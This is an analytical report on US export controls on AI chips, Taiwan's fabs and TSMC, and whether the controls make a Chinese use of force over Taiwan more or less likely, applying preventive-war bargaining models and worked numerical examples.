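# Export controls on AI chips and China's incentive to use force over Taiwan

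## The chips, the controls and the dispute over Taiwan

US export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The United States introduced the controls in October 2022 and has rewritten them at least once a year since, most recently in November 2026. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips, most of them in Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that China claims as its own. China has not ruled out taking the island by force.

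Analysts disagree about whether the controls affect the risk of war. Some think they make an attack more likely, because a China that cannot buy the chips loses less if a war stops their production, and it may conclude that its position will only get worse. Others think the controls make an attack less likely, because they slow the modernisation of China's armed forces. Still others think they hardly matter, because Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons that have little to do with chips. Much depends on which control is meant, since Washington has imposed several different ones rather than one ban.

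### How an AI chip comes to exist

An AI chip is a processor for training and running large AI models in data centres. The best-known examples are Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. An AI chip does this with thousands of small arithmetic units working at once, whereas a laptop's processor has a few versatile cores. These units need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so the chip sits beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Fast links connect thousands of chips so they work as one machine. People in the field call the total processing power "compute".

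The American firms Nvidia, AMD and Google do most of the design work, with Google designing chips for its own use. None of them owns a chip factory, or fab, so they send their designs to TSMC, whose fabs print them onto silicon wafers. TSMC makes Nvidia's H200 in Taiwan, as Republic World reported in *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply most of the other critical machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply the memory.

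A finished wafer still needs packaging. For an AI chip, this means mounting the processor and its memory side by side on a base that wires them together, and TSMC does most of that in Taiwan too. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into servers, partly in Taiwan and partly in plants abroad. The steps most concentrated in Taiwan are therefore fabrication and advanced packaging. TSMC has begun to make Nvidia wafers in Arizona, but moving either step out of Taiwan would be slow.

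### What China claims and what the United States has promised

The People's Republic of China regards Taiwan as one of its provinces, though it has never governed the island. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out, and leaves Beijing to judge when that has happened.

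The United States recognises the government in Beijing and "acknowledges", without endorsing, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits the United States to make defensive arms available to Taiwan and to maintain its own capacity to resist force against the island, but does not require it to fight. Presidents have mostly refused to say in advance whether they would send forces, a policy called strategic ambiguity. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Trump had told Xi the United States does not support Taiwan independence, according to Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026). The United States has long used that wording, but this report of it comes from the Chinese side. Fakti.bg's *Expert* reported that a $14 billion package of US arms for Taiwan was still awaiting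 the administration's approval at the time.

China could use force against Taiwan in several ways. In an invasion, China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), would have to carry troops across a strait about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, land them under fire and take the capital. In a blockade, Chinese ships, aircraft and mines would stop traffic to the island, which imports nearly all of its fuel. Beijing could tighten or relax a blockade, and could begin with coastguard inspections that it would describe as law enforcement. China could also launch missile and air strikes on bases, ports or power stations without landing troops, either to coerce Taiwan's government or to prepare for an invasion.

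The difference between an invasion and more limited force matters for any argument about chips, because only an invasion could give China possession of Taiwan's fabs. A blockade or a few strikes might be enough if China's aim were to deprive the United States of chips.

### Chip controls, equipment controls and foundry rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, administers three sets of rules that newspapers tend to treat as one.

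Chip controls require a licence to sell AI chips to China or to give Chinese companies large-scale use of them. They take effect at once, and Washington can loosen them as quickly. Equipment controls restrict the sale to China of machines for making advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan have their own versions, and ASML has never been allowed to sell China an EUV machine. Equipment controls work over years by limiting what Chinese fabs can produce. Foundry rules govern when contract manufacturers ("foundries") such as TSMC may make advanced chips for Chinese designers such as Huawei.

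The three types of controls seem likely to affect Beijing's incentives differently. Chip controls deny China a product it would otherwise buy. Foundry rules deny it the use of Taiwanese fabs, so they most directly affect how much China would lose if those fabs stopped operating. Equipment controls make it harder for China to end its dependence on foreign chips. If Chinese leaders fear lasting inferiority, equipment controls are the most likely to increase that fear.

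The controls reach Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, under which BIS claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or machines. TSMC's fabs use many American machines, so BIS can tell the company which Chinese customers to refuse.

### The rules of 2022 to January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first comprehensive rule on 7 October 2022. It covered AI chips, the computers that contain them and certain items for making chips, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence if it reached both of two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded by reducing its chips' data-exchange speed without changing their processing power, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800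 and H800.

A year later BIS closed that gap with two rules, issued on 17 October 2023 and effective a month later. They replaced link speed with "performance density" as the test, meaning processing power relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The change also stopped sellers from dividing one powerful design into several small ones. The rules widened the licence requirement to 43 countries, to catch shipments sent to China through other countries, and added manufacturing equipment, apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese lists.

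These rules measure processing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. From 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China, whatever its density.

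The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the rules would restrict China's ability to obtain technologies "to modernize its military capabilities". In a later release, BIS named China's ability to buy advanced chips and its ability to make them as targets.

The third big package, which took effect on 2 December 2024, dealt mainly with the second target. It placed controls on high-bandwidth memory, added two foreign direct product rules and clarified the rules on software keys that unlock chipmaking tools. It also updated the definition of an advanced chip. According to Holland & Knight (2024), a processor counts as advanced if it is made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or if it has non-planar transistors. This definition covers far more than AI chips and is used again in the foundry rules.

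In *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs summarised the aims of the December 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing the growth of its own chip industry. The officials quoted in the Bureau's release, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, still spoke of military modernisation, but the release also credited earlier controls with hindering China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors and AI. A reader in Beijing could easily find a broader purpose in it than limiting China's military.

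In its last days the Biden administration issued two more rules. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence for AI chips everywhere in the world and capped how many most countries could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The second rule, which remained in force, came after analysts took apart a Huawei AI processor in late 2024 and found silicon from TSMC, which US rules barred from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries to presume that any processor they made at 16/14 nanometres or below was a controlled data-centre chip, unless the designer had a trusted status or a reliable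 party attested that the chip had too few transistors to be one.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had built the H20 to stay under the 2023 thresholds, with about a seventh of the H100's processing power but plenty of memory. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which ended sales. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

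In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has the full processing power of an H100 and more memory. BIS put the decision into law on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From then on, BIS judged each application to sell such chips to China on its merits instead of starting from a presumption of denial.

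The exports came with strict conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026), and the buyer had to screen out unauthorised remote users. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that it could test a sample from each batch. The chips were also subject to a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the United States, according to Financial Express in *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Finally, the seller had to certify that production for China would not take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. This condition concerns Taiwan without naming it, since US law in effect puts American customers ahead of Chinese ones in the queue for these chips at TSMC.

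More Chinese buyers held US licences for Nvidia's H200 chips by July 2026, but deliveries were still negligible, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August the first consignments reached ByteDance and Tencent under import licences that China had begun to issue case by case, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld permission to import them into the mainland, Republic World reported. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

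This history complicates the claim that Washington deprives China of chips. For much of 2026, either government could block sales of the H200 to China, and Beijing did. Washington did withhold better chips. It never approved sales of Blackwell, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips, as The Straits Times noted in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. US policy also reversed several times in two years, which makes it hard for anyone in Beijing to forecast the controls over a decade.

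### The rule of November 2026

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers the renting of chips. After October 2023 Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared they could rent time on them in other countries, and data centres were built in Malaysia and neighbouring countries to serve them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the new rule to that trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to keep companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI.)

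A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese. The rule also covers companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. It adds together the capacity of linked data centres so that an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster into smaller ones on paper.

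Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Dividing by the H100's 15,800 TPP gives nearly the same number. By comparison, the cluster that xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 had 100,000 H100s. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for research and modest services, but it cannot train a leading model on 750 of them.

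The requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Malaysia starts to serve a Chinese client above the threshold, its operator needs a licence, and operators already serving such clients have 90 days from 19 November to get one. The one notable exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content to users, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

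BIS also now requires a licence for any shipment of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it sees a heightened risk that the chips will end up with prohibited users. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, but other law firms' accounts mention only the five countries.

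The foundry provisions drew less notice but may matter more for Taiwan. They keep the presumption of January 2025 but remove two of the ways to rebut it for designers that are based, or have a parent company, in China, certain other listed countries or the five newly added ones (National Law Review, 2026). Such a designer generally needs BIS's approval or authorisation before TSMC can treat its chip as harmless. TSMC has put several shipments on hold while it checks its customers, according to a Nikkei Asia report cited in *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026), though TSMC has not confirmed this. Nikkei's unnamed source said that the rule also covers processors for smartphones and self-driving cars. If that is right, Chinese companies stand to lose much of their access to Taiwan's fabs for products unrelated to large AI models, and with it a good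 part of their interest in those fabs staying open.

It is unclear how much of the rule will survive. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, and it backed a bill in Congress that would give it power to regulate such services. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS also maintains that its 2023 wording already made some of the renting illegal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) counts this among the agency's "contestable assertions". Morrison Foerster also describes the controls as expanding progressively since 2022 "in fits and starts", which seems fair given that the H200 policy loosened them.

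### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan's government has added its own restrictions more slowly. In 2025 it restricted exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest foundry, and Beijing condemned the step. That November it announced licence requirements for 18 more kinds of goods, including advanced semiconductor equipment, according to *Taiwan to Tighten Export Control of High-Tech Goods* (2025), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik relaying a Taipei Times report.

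Sending AI chips to China without permission was still not a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors had to charge smugglers under other laws. The Business Times reported in *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) that the government was considering a change in June 2026, though its leaders had voiced discomfort about restricting the industry behind the island's stock market boom. In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its list of controlled goods, and linked this to commitments in a trade agreement with Washington, but he gave no starting date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China* (2026). Offenders would face up to five years in prison, Tom's Hardware noted in *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Once the measures are in force, Taiwan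 will be denying China the chips, as the United States already does.

### Six ways the controls could matter

The controls could change China's incentive to use force by several routes, and they do not all point the same way.

- If Chinese leaders come to believe that the controls will leave China permanently behind in AI, they may prefer a war soon to a weaker position later.
- Because American companies depend on the same Taiwanese fabs, China could answer the controls by cutting off the US supply, for which a blockade or strikes would be enough.
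- The less China gets from Taiwan's fabs in peacetime, the less it loses in a war that shuts them.
- A China that can neither buy the best chips nor make them might put a higher value on capturing the fabs, provided it could run them afterwards.
- By slowing the PLA's use of AI, the controls may weaken the force that would have to carry out an attack, and so make one less attractive.
- The controls may persuade Beijing that the United States means to hold China down whatever it does, and that hostility could make restraint over Taiwan seem pointless.

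## When a closing window makes attack attractive

China might start a preventive war out of fear that the controls will leave it permanently behind in AI. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be in a worse position later, and a closing window is the period in which force still offers more than it will later. The historian A.J.P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers of Europe from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But states often expect to decline and do not attack anyone, so fear of decline cannot be enough by itself. Formal models specify how large and how fast a decline must be to lead to war.

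### Why a state may fight although a deal would leave both sides better off

War destroys lives, money and often part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division of the prize would leave each side with more than it can expect from a war. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on such a division. One reason is that leaders know their own strength and resolve better than their opponent does, and they have an incentive to bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and no higher authority can enforce it.

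Sovereignty over Taiwan is hard to divide, but Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility alone does not explain why states fight. Two states could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the war. But the loser of the draw could still choose to fight, which is again a commitment problem.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states, A and B, divide something of value every year. A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war, after which the winner decides the division for good. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first year, then rises to p₂ and stays there. Once A has grown stronger, it will demand so much that B is only just willing to accept rather than fight. B can foresee this in the first year, while it is still strong. The most A can do to buy B off is to let it have everything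 in that first year. If even this is not enough, B attacks at once, which happens when

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here c_B is the harm a war would do to B, measured in years' worth of the prize. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a state values next year compared with this one. In words, B attacks if it expects to lose too much power too quickly relative to the harm a war would do to it.

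Neither state in this model misjudges the other, and both would like to avoid the damage of fighting. B is the declining state and, in Fearon's words, "fears the peace it will have to accept", though it does not expect A to attack it later. Fearon interprets the 1991 Gulf War this way. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but controlling so much of the world's oil would have given it leverage over a country that relied on oil. Similarly, Austrian and German leaders in 1914 feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been worthless because nobody could have enforced it.

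Powell found the same mechanism at work in settings as different as preventive wars and coups, and stated it more generally. Let V be the total value of what the two sides have to divide, now and in all later years. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what each could secure by fighting in year t. Bargaining then breaks down if

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is how much A's power grows from one year to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, meaning the losses that A and its opponent avoid by not fighting. War follows when A's power grows by more than this surplus.

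Fearon assumes that A, once stronger, keeps everything that peace saves. Powell's condition is met only if B would fight even if A later took no more than a war would bring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two sides start with even chances, that δ is 0.9 and that a war would reduce each side's payoff by a tenth of the total value. On Fearon's assumption, B attacks if it expects A's chance of winning to rise above about 57 per cent. In Powell's version, the threshold is about 77 per cent. Beijing's incentive to attack would thus depend on how hard it expects Washington to bargain once it is ahead, as well as on how far ahead it expects Washington to get.

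Applying this to chip controls means treating the United States as the rising state and China as the declining one, at least in AI, which reverses their usual roles in arguments about preventive war. The shift in power would also have to be large and rapid, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls economic shifts of that kind "exceedingly rare".

Some people expect AI to be the exception. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that a state might use superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to find a rival's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that works. Either would undermine the rival's ability to retaliate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to this prospect and concludes that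 commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

Fearon also describes a remedy, in which a rising state gives away part of the source of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this when they let rivals take territory to match their own gains. Selling AI chips to China would be a transfer of this kind. This works only if the weaker side can rely on the transfer. Washington could withdraw the licences for Nvidia's H200 as quickly as it had offered them, so they gave Beijing little to rely on.

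### Attack now or wait: an example with invented numbers

A simpler calculation with invented numbers illustrates the choice. Suppose control of Taiwan is worth 100 to Beijing, an attack has a 0.5 chance of success, and war causes losses of 60 whether or not the attack succeeds. Attacking then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10, where zero is the value of China's present situation. If China waits, it gets the value of the later peace multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9.

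| What Beijing expects | Chance of success | Cost of war | Attack now | Later peace | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerable peace | 0.5 | 60 | −10 | 5 | 4.5 | Wait |
| Lasting inferiority in AI | 0.5 | 60 | −10 | −20 | −18 | Attack |
| Inferiority, and controls have weakened the PLA | 0.4 | 60 | −20 | −20 | −18 | Wait |
| Inferiority, a weaker PLA, and lost trade has made war cheaper | 0.4 | 52 | −12 | −20 | −18 | Attack |

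War makes China worse off in every row. Where attack is the better choice, it is better only because Beijing expects peace to be even worse. In the last row, China's loss from war falls from 60 to 52 because it already gets few chips from Taiwan and so has less to lose when the fabs stop. The controls can therefore change what China expects from peace, its chance of success and its loss from war at the same time, and the better choice switches between attack and peace each time another of these effects is included.

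With the odds and costs in the first row, attacking is better only if the later peace is worth less than about −11. If the value of the peace China expects falls from 40 to 5, China still does better to wait. A closing window matters only when war now is better than the peace expected later. Arguments that Beijing is "running out of time" often show that China's position will get worse without showing that it will become worse than a war.

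The value of the later peace depends largely on things that have little to do with chips, such as whether Taiwan's voters might one day accept some form of union, how China's economy does and how other countries treat China. In the first row, the controls would have to lower that value by about 16 points, a sixth of what Taiwan itself is worth in the example, to tip the decision toward attack. If politics had already lowered it to −10, a further loss of two points would be enough. Whether the controls could tip the decision therefore depends heavily on how Beijing sees its prospects apart from chips.

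The table also leaves out the option of waiting and attacking later. Suppose Beijing expects lasting inferiority but its odds of success stay at 0.5. An attack next year would again yield −10, which is worth −9 today after discounting. China would therefore do better to postpone the war, and could do so again the following year. It attacks now only if it expects its chance of success to fall, in this case to below about 0.49. The required drop is small, but a country that expects its army to be stronger next year has a reason to wait, even if it expects to do badly in peacetime.

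### The argument that the silicon shield is becoming a target

In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (2025), Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology apply the logic of the closing window to AI chips. The "silicon shield" is the idea that dependence on Taiwan's chips deters China from attacking the island and commits the United States to its defence. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that US export controls have weakened the deterrent to China, because China now gets fewer of the chips that an attack would put at risk.

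They argue that peace across the Taiwan Strait was already under strain before the United States and China began competing over AI. Taiwan's public increasingly rejects unification, China's military build-up has shifted the military balance in its favour, and Americans are tired of wars abroad. Many US policymakers now believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a range of tasks, may arrive within a few years and give whoever has it a decisive advantage. The United States has acted on that belief by rapidly building data centres and restricting China's access to chips.

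The restrictions had begun to hurt by August 2025, when Powers-Riggs and Bresnick wrote. The head of Huawei's cloud business had admitted in 2024 that computing power was limited in China. The chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, called the lack of advanced chips the company's biggest problem, and DeepSeek had to delay a model because it was short of compute. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expected the gap to widen with each new generation of American chips unless Washington relaxed the controls.

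Yet the American lead depends on Taiwan. Even chips made at TSMC's Arizona plant had to go back to Taiwan for packaging. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Until then, an attack that stopped the fabs would slow American AI and give China a chance to catch up or pull ahead. Once fabs outside Taiwan can meet American demand, the same attack would achieve much less. If Beijing believed the United States was close to a breakthrough, it might therefore see an attack as a way to take Taiwan and even out the AI race at the same time.

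Several political dates fall in the same years. Xi has ordered the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027, and the Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader. The United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028. These dates add little to the argument about chips, though they make the period look dangerous. Xi's order is not a decision to attack, and the timing of the congress does not depend on the AI industry.

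This argument involves two closing windows. The first closes when the United States gains a lead in AI that China can never make up, and the second closes when American companies no longer need Taiwan's fabs. Fear of a decisive American lead gives China a motive to attack, while American reliance on the fabs would make an attack on Taiwan useful for preventing that lead. Export controls may strengthen the fear, but they don't cause the second window to close, which happens only as companies build fabs and packaging plants elsewhere. If Washington dropped every control tomorrow and TSMC kept building in Arizona, China would still gain less each year from cutting off American chips.

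The end of American reliance would not be enough to provoke a war either. In the worked example, reliance makes an attack more rewarding now than it will be later, but it doesn't change the value of the peace China expects. If war is already worse than that peace, China has no reason to hurry just because war will soon be even worse. The approaching end of American reliance gives Beijing a reason to attack before it ends only if Beijing also has a real fear of lasting inferiority.

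The case for attack also depends on when a decisive breakthrough would come. An attack on the fabs would stop the supply of new chips, but American data centres would keep the ones they already have, so it would probably come too late to prevent a breakthrough that was only a few months away. If the breakthrough were ten years away, companies would have time to build fabs elsewhere, and China would have time to catch up. The case is strongest if the breakthrough is a few years off, and Chinese leaders would have to be confident of that before starting a war on that basis.

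Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that AI adds an incentive to use force, but they expect political considerations to remain the main factor. They also list reasons for Xi to hold back: a fragile economy, doubts about the PLA after its corruption scandals, and the possibility that Beijing thinks the talk of AGI is overblown. Their argument is plausible but hard to test, since the added incentive might be large or negligible.

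US military preparations could also create a closing window. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) warns that American efforts to strengthen deterrence could push Beijing to use force before its prospects worsen. Its publisher, Defense Priorities, favours a more restrained US foreign policy. If the warning is right, a Chinese attack in the next few years might be motivated more by arms deliveries and bases than by chip controls, and outsiders would struggle to tell which mattered more.

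### Why China might prefer to wait

A state whose power is growing normally has a good reason to keep the peace, because it can expect better terms later. Monteiro and Debs draw this prediction from the models of Fearon and Powell. Much in Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's own account suggests that China is such a state. The military balance in the strait had moved in its favour, its best AI models were only a few months behind the American ones, and it was expanding its own chip production, with mixed success. If Chinese leaders expect these trends to continue, they will expect waiting to bring both better peace terms and a better chance of winning a war.

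The move of chip production out of Taiwan could even give China more reason to wait. Part of the "silicon shield" is that the United States has more reason to defend Taiwan while it depends on the island's fabs. As American companies come to rely less on Taiwan, an attack would do less damage to American AI, but the United States may also be less willing to fight. If China mainly wants to take Taiwan, it should welcome that change. It would have a reason to hurry only if it cared more about slowing American AI than about taking Taiwan.

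*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a similar condition. It argues that an American race to superintelligence would risk a great-power war, but that it might not if, among other possible conditions, China thinks its own chances of winning are good enough that it need not risk an attack. The paper argues that this is little comfort, because it requires a dangerously close race. The export controls' effect on Beijing's fear therefore depends on how well Beijing thinks they work. If Chinese leaders think their own industry will overcome the controls, they can be patient. They have more to fear if they think the controls will hold, especially the equipment controls.

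Monteiro and Debs doubt that rising states always wait. In their model, a challenger invests in its own growth, but a stronger state, the hegemon, can take part of the proceeds through tariffs or sanctions, so the challenger invests less than it otherwise would. Winning a war would end the hegemon's hold and let the challenger invest freely. War breaks out when the output lost to this underinvestment exceeds the war's combined cost to both sides. The challenger fights because of the hegemon's present dominance, so it may attack even though its own power is growing. The model implies that it will attack before it has risen rather than after, because a stronger challenger gets better terms and has less reason to fight. Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2018), in *Growth, Import Dependence, and War*, similarly conclude that a country that is catching up may attack if others can blockade the imports it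 depends on, as Japan did in 1941.

This is the best theoretical reply to the argument that China gains by waiting, and it fits export controls closely because they are a case of a dominant state holding back another's growth. But the model also gives reasons to think China is a poor candidate for such a war. The risk is greatest when the challenger is too weak militarily to bargain for better terms and has little economic sphere of its own. China has nuclear weapons, is the world's largest manufacturer, and can answer sanctions with its own, for example by using its control over rare earth metals. In the model, a challenger that wins escapes the hegemon's hold altogether, but China could take Taiwan and still depend on American chip designs and on machines from the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments would be unlikely to relax their controls after an invasion.

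### Doubts about how much AI matters

This argument assumes that Chinese leaders believe AI could give the United States a decisive and lasting advantage, and it is uncertain whether they do. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe a China that seems more interested in using AI in robotics and other applications than in reaching AGI first, and that experiments with approaches other than large language models. A government with that outlook would see a shortage of the best chips as harmful to its economy and its army, but would have no reason to see it as a threat to its survival. The value of later peace in the worked example might then fall by a few points but stay well above the level at which war looks better. Beijing's decision to keep several hundred thousand H200s waiting in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with panic over American AI, though it could also reflect a wish to protect Chinese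 chipmakers.

American behaviour might change that outlook, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may not be racing at present but could feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick similarly write that rapid progress in American laboratories, continued controls and heated rhetoric might lead Beijing to think again. The rhetoric has not cooled since they wrote. The title of the US government's November 2026 rule refers to "American Super Intelligence Technology". A Chinese official who had dismissed AGI as a sales pitch might wonder why Washington was now putting such language in its regulations.

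In this theory, the danger therefore depends less on what AI can do than on what Chinese leaders think it will do. A mistaken belief in a coming American monopoly would create the same incentive to attack as a correct one. If AI really were about to give the United States such a monopoly and Chinese leaders did not notice, they would not have that incentive to attack before the window closed.

### Sabotage, blockade and other cheaper means

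Even a Chinese leadership badly frightened of American AI could respond without invading Taiwan. Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI) argue that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical strikes on data centres.

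Hendrycks and colleagues write that the mere pursuit of a decisive breakthrough could tempt rivals to act while they still can, and they recall two precedents from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both the Soviet Union and China went on to build nuclear arsenals. Evidently, governments can expect a grave shift in power and still not attack to prevent it.

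If China can slow American AI through sabotage, its fear of that AI gives it less reason to attack Taiwan. A cyberattack on a training run costs far less than invading Taiwan, and China could deny it, so a state that wants only to slow its rival should try sabotage first. But sabotage may not achieve much, because American companies can repair damaged systems and restart training, and they run many data centres. Military strikes on those data centres would be attacks on the territory of a nuclear power. Taiwan's fabs are fewer and much harder to replace, and they stand on an island that Beijing regards as its own, so they might remain a tempting target if sabotage failed.

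Even then, China would not need to seize the fabs. A blockade would be enough, and Beijing could lift it in return for American concessions, whereas destroying the fabs with missiles would forfeit both that bargaining power and the fabs themselves. So if the aim is to slow American AI, the closing window makes a blockade more attractive than an invasion. China also has economic weapons that involve no force. It has already restricted exports of rare earths, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick note that this kind of leverage may diminish over time, which gives Beijing a reason to use it early.

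An invasion makes sense only if Beijing wants Taiwan for its own sake and regards the harm to American AI as a bonus. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument depends on this combination, since they describe an offensive that would serve both aims. Fear of American AI might therefore tip a close decision, or bring forward an attack that Beijing had planned for later, but it is much less likely to cause an invasion that China had no other reason to launch.

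### Sanctions in place of preventive war

One strand of the theory suggests that controls can make war less likely. In *Sanctions and Preventive War*, McCormack and Pascoe (2017) use a formal model of a state that fears its rival's rise. The state can impose sanctions to slow the rival down instead of attacking now or accepting decline. In the model, sanctions smooth out a shift in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war. Sanctions may therefore have worked even if the country that imposed them ends up weaker than it was, because the proper comparison is with what would have happened without them.

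In the model, the effect of sanctions depends on their severity, according to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article. The sanctions hurt both economies but shift military power towards the country that imposes them. Moderate sanctions sharply reduce the probability of war. Sanctions that are too weak leave the military balance unchanged, while the target of overly severe sanctions may arm rapidly or attack before they take effect. One historical example is the American embargo on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, which cut Iran off from spare parts for its Western weapons. By the end of the war, only 12 of its original 500 helicopters were fit to fly. Iran did not attack the United States to escape the embargo, but it had little ability to do so.

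When the model is applied to China, the United States is the worried state and chip controls are its alternative to something worse. It is unclear what the worse option would be, since Washington is not seriously considering a preventive war against China. Sabotage of Chinese AI projects, as described by Hendrycks and colleagues, is a more realistic candidate. If controls make American leaders feel secure enough not to sabotage Chinese data centres, they do contribute to peace, but the conflict they prevent is not a war over Taiwan.

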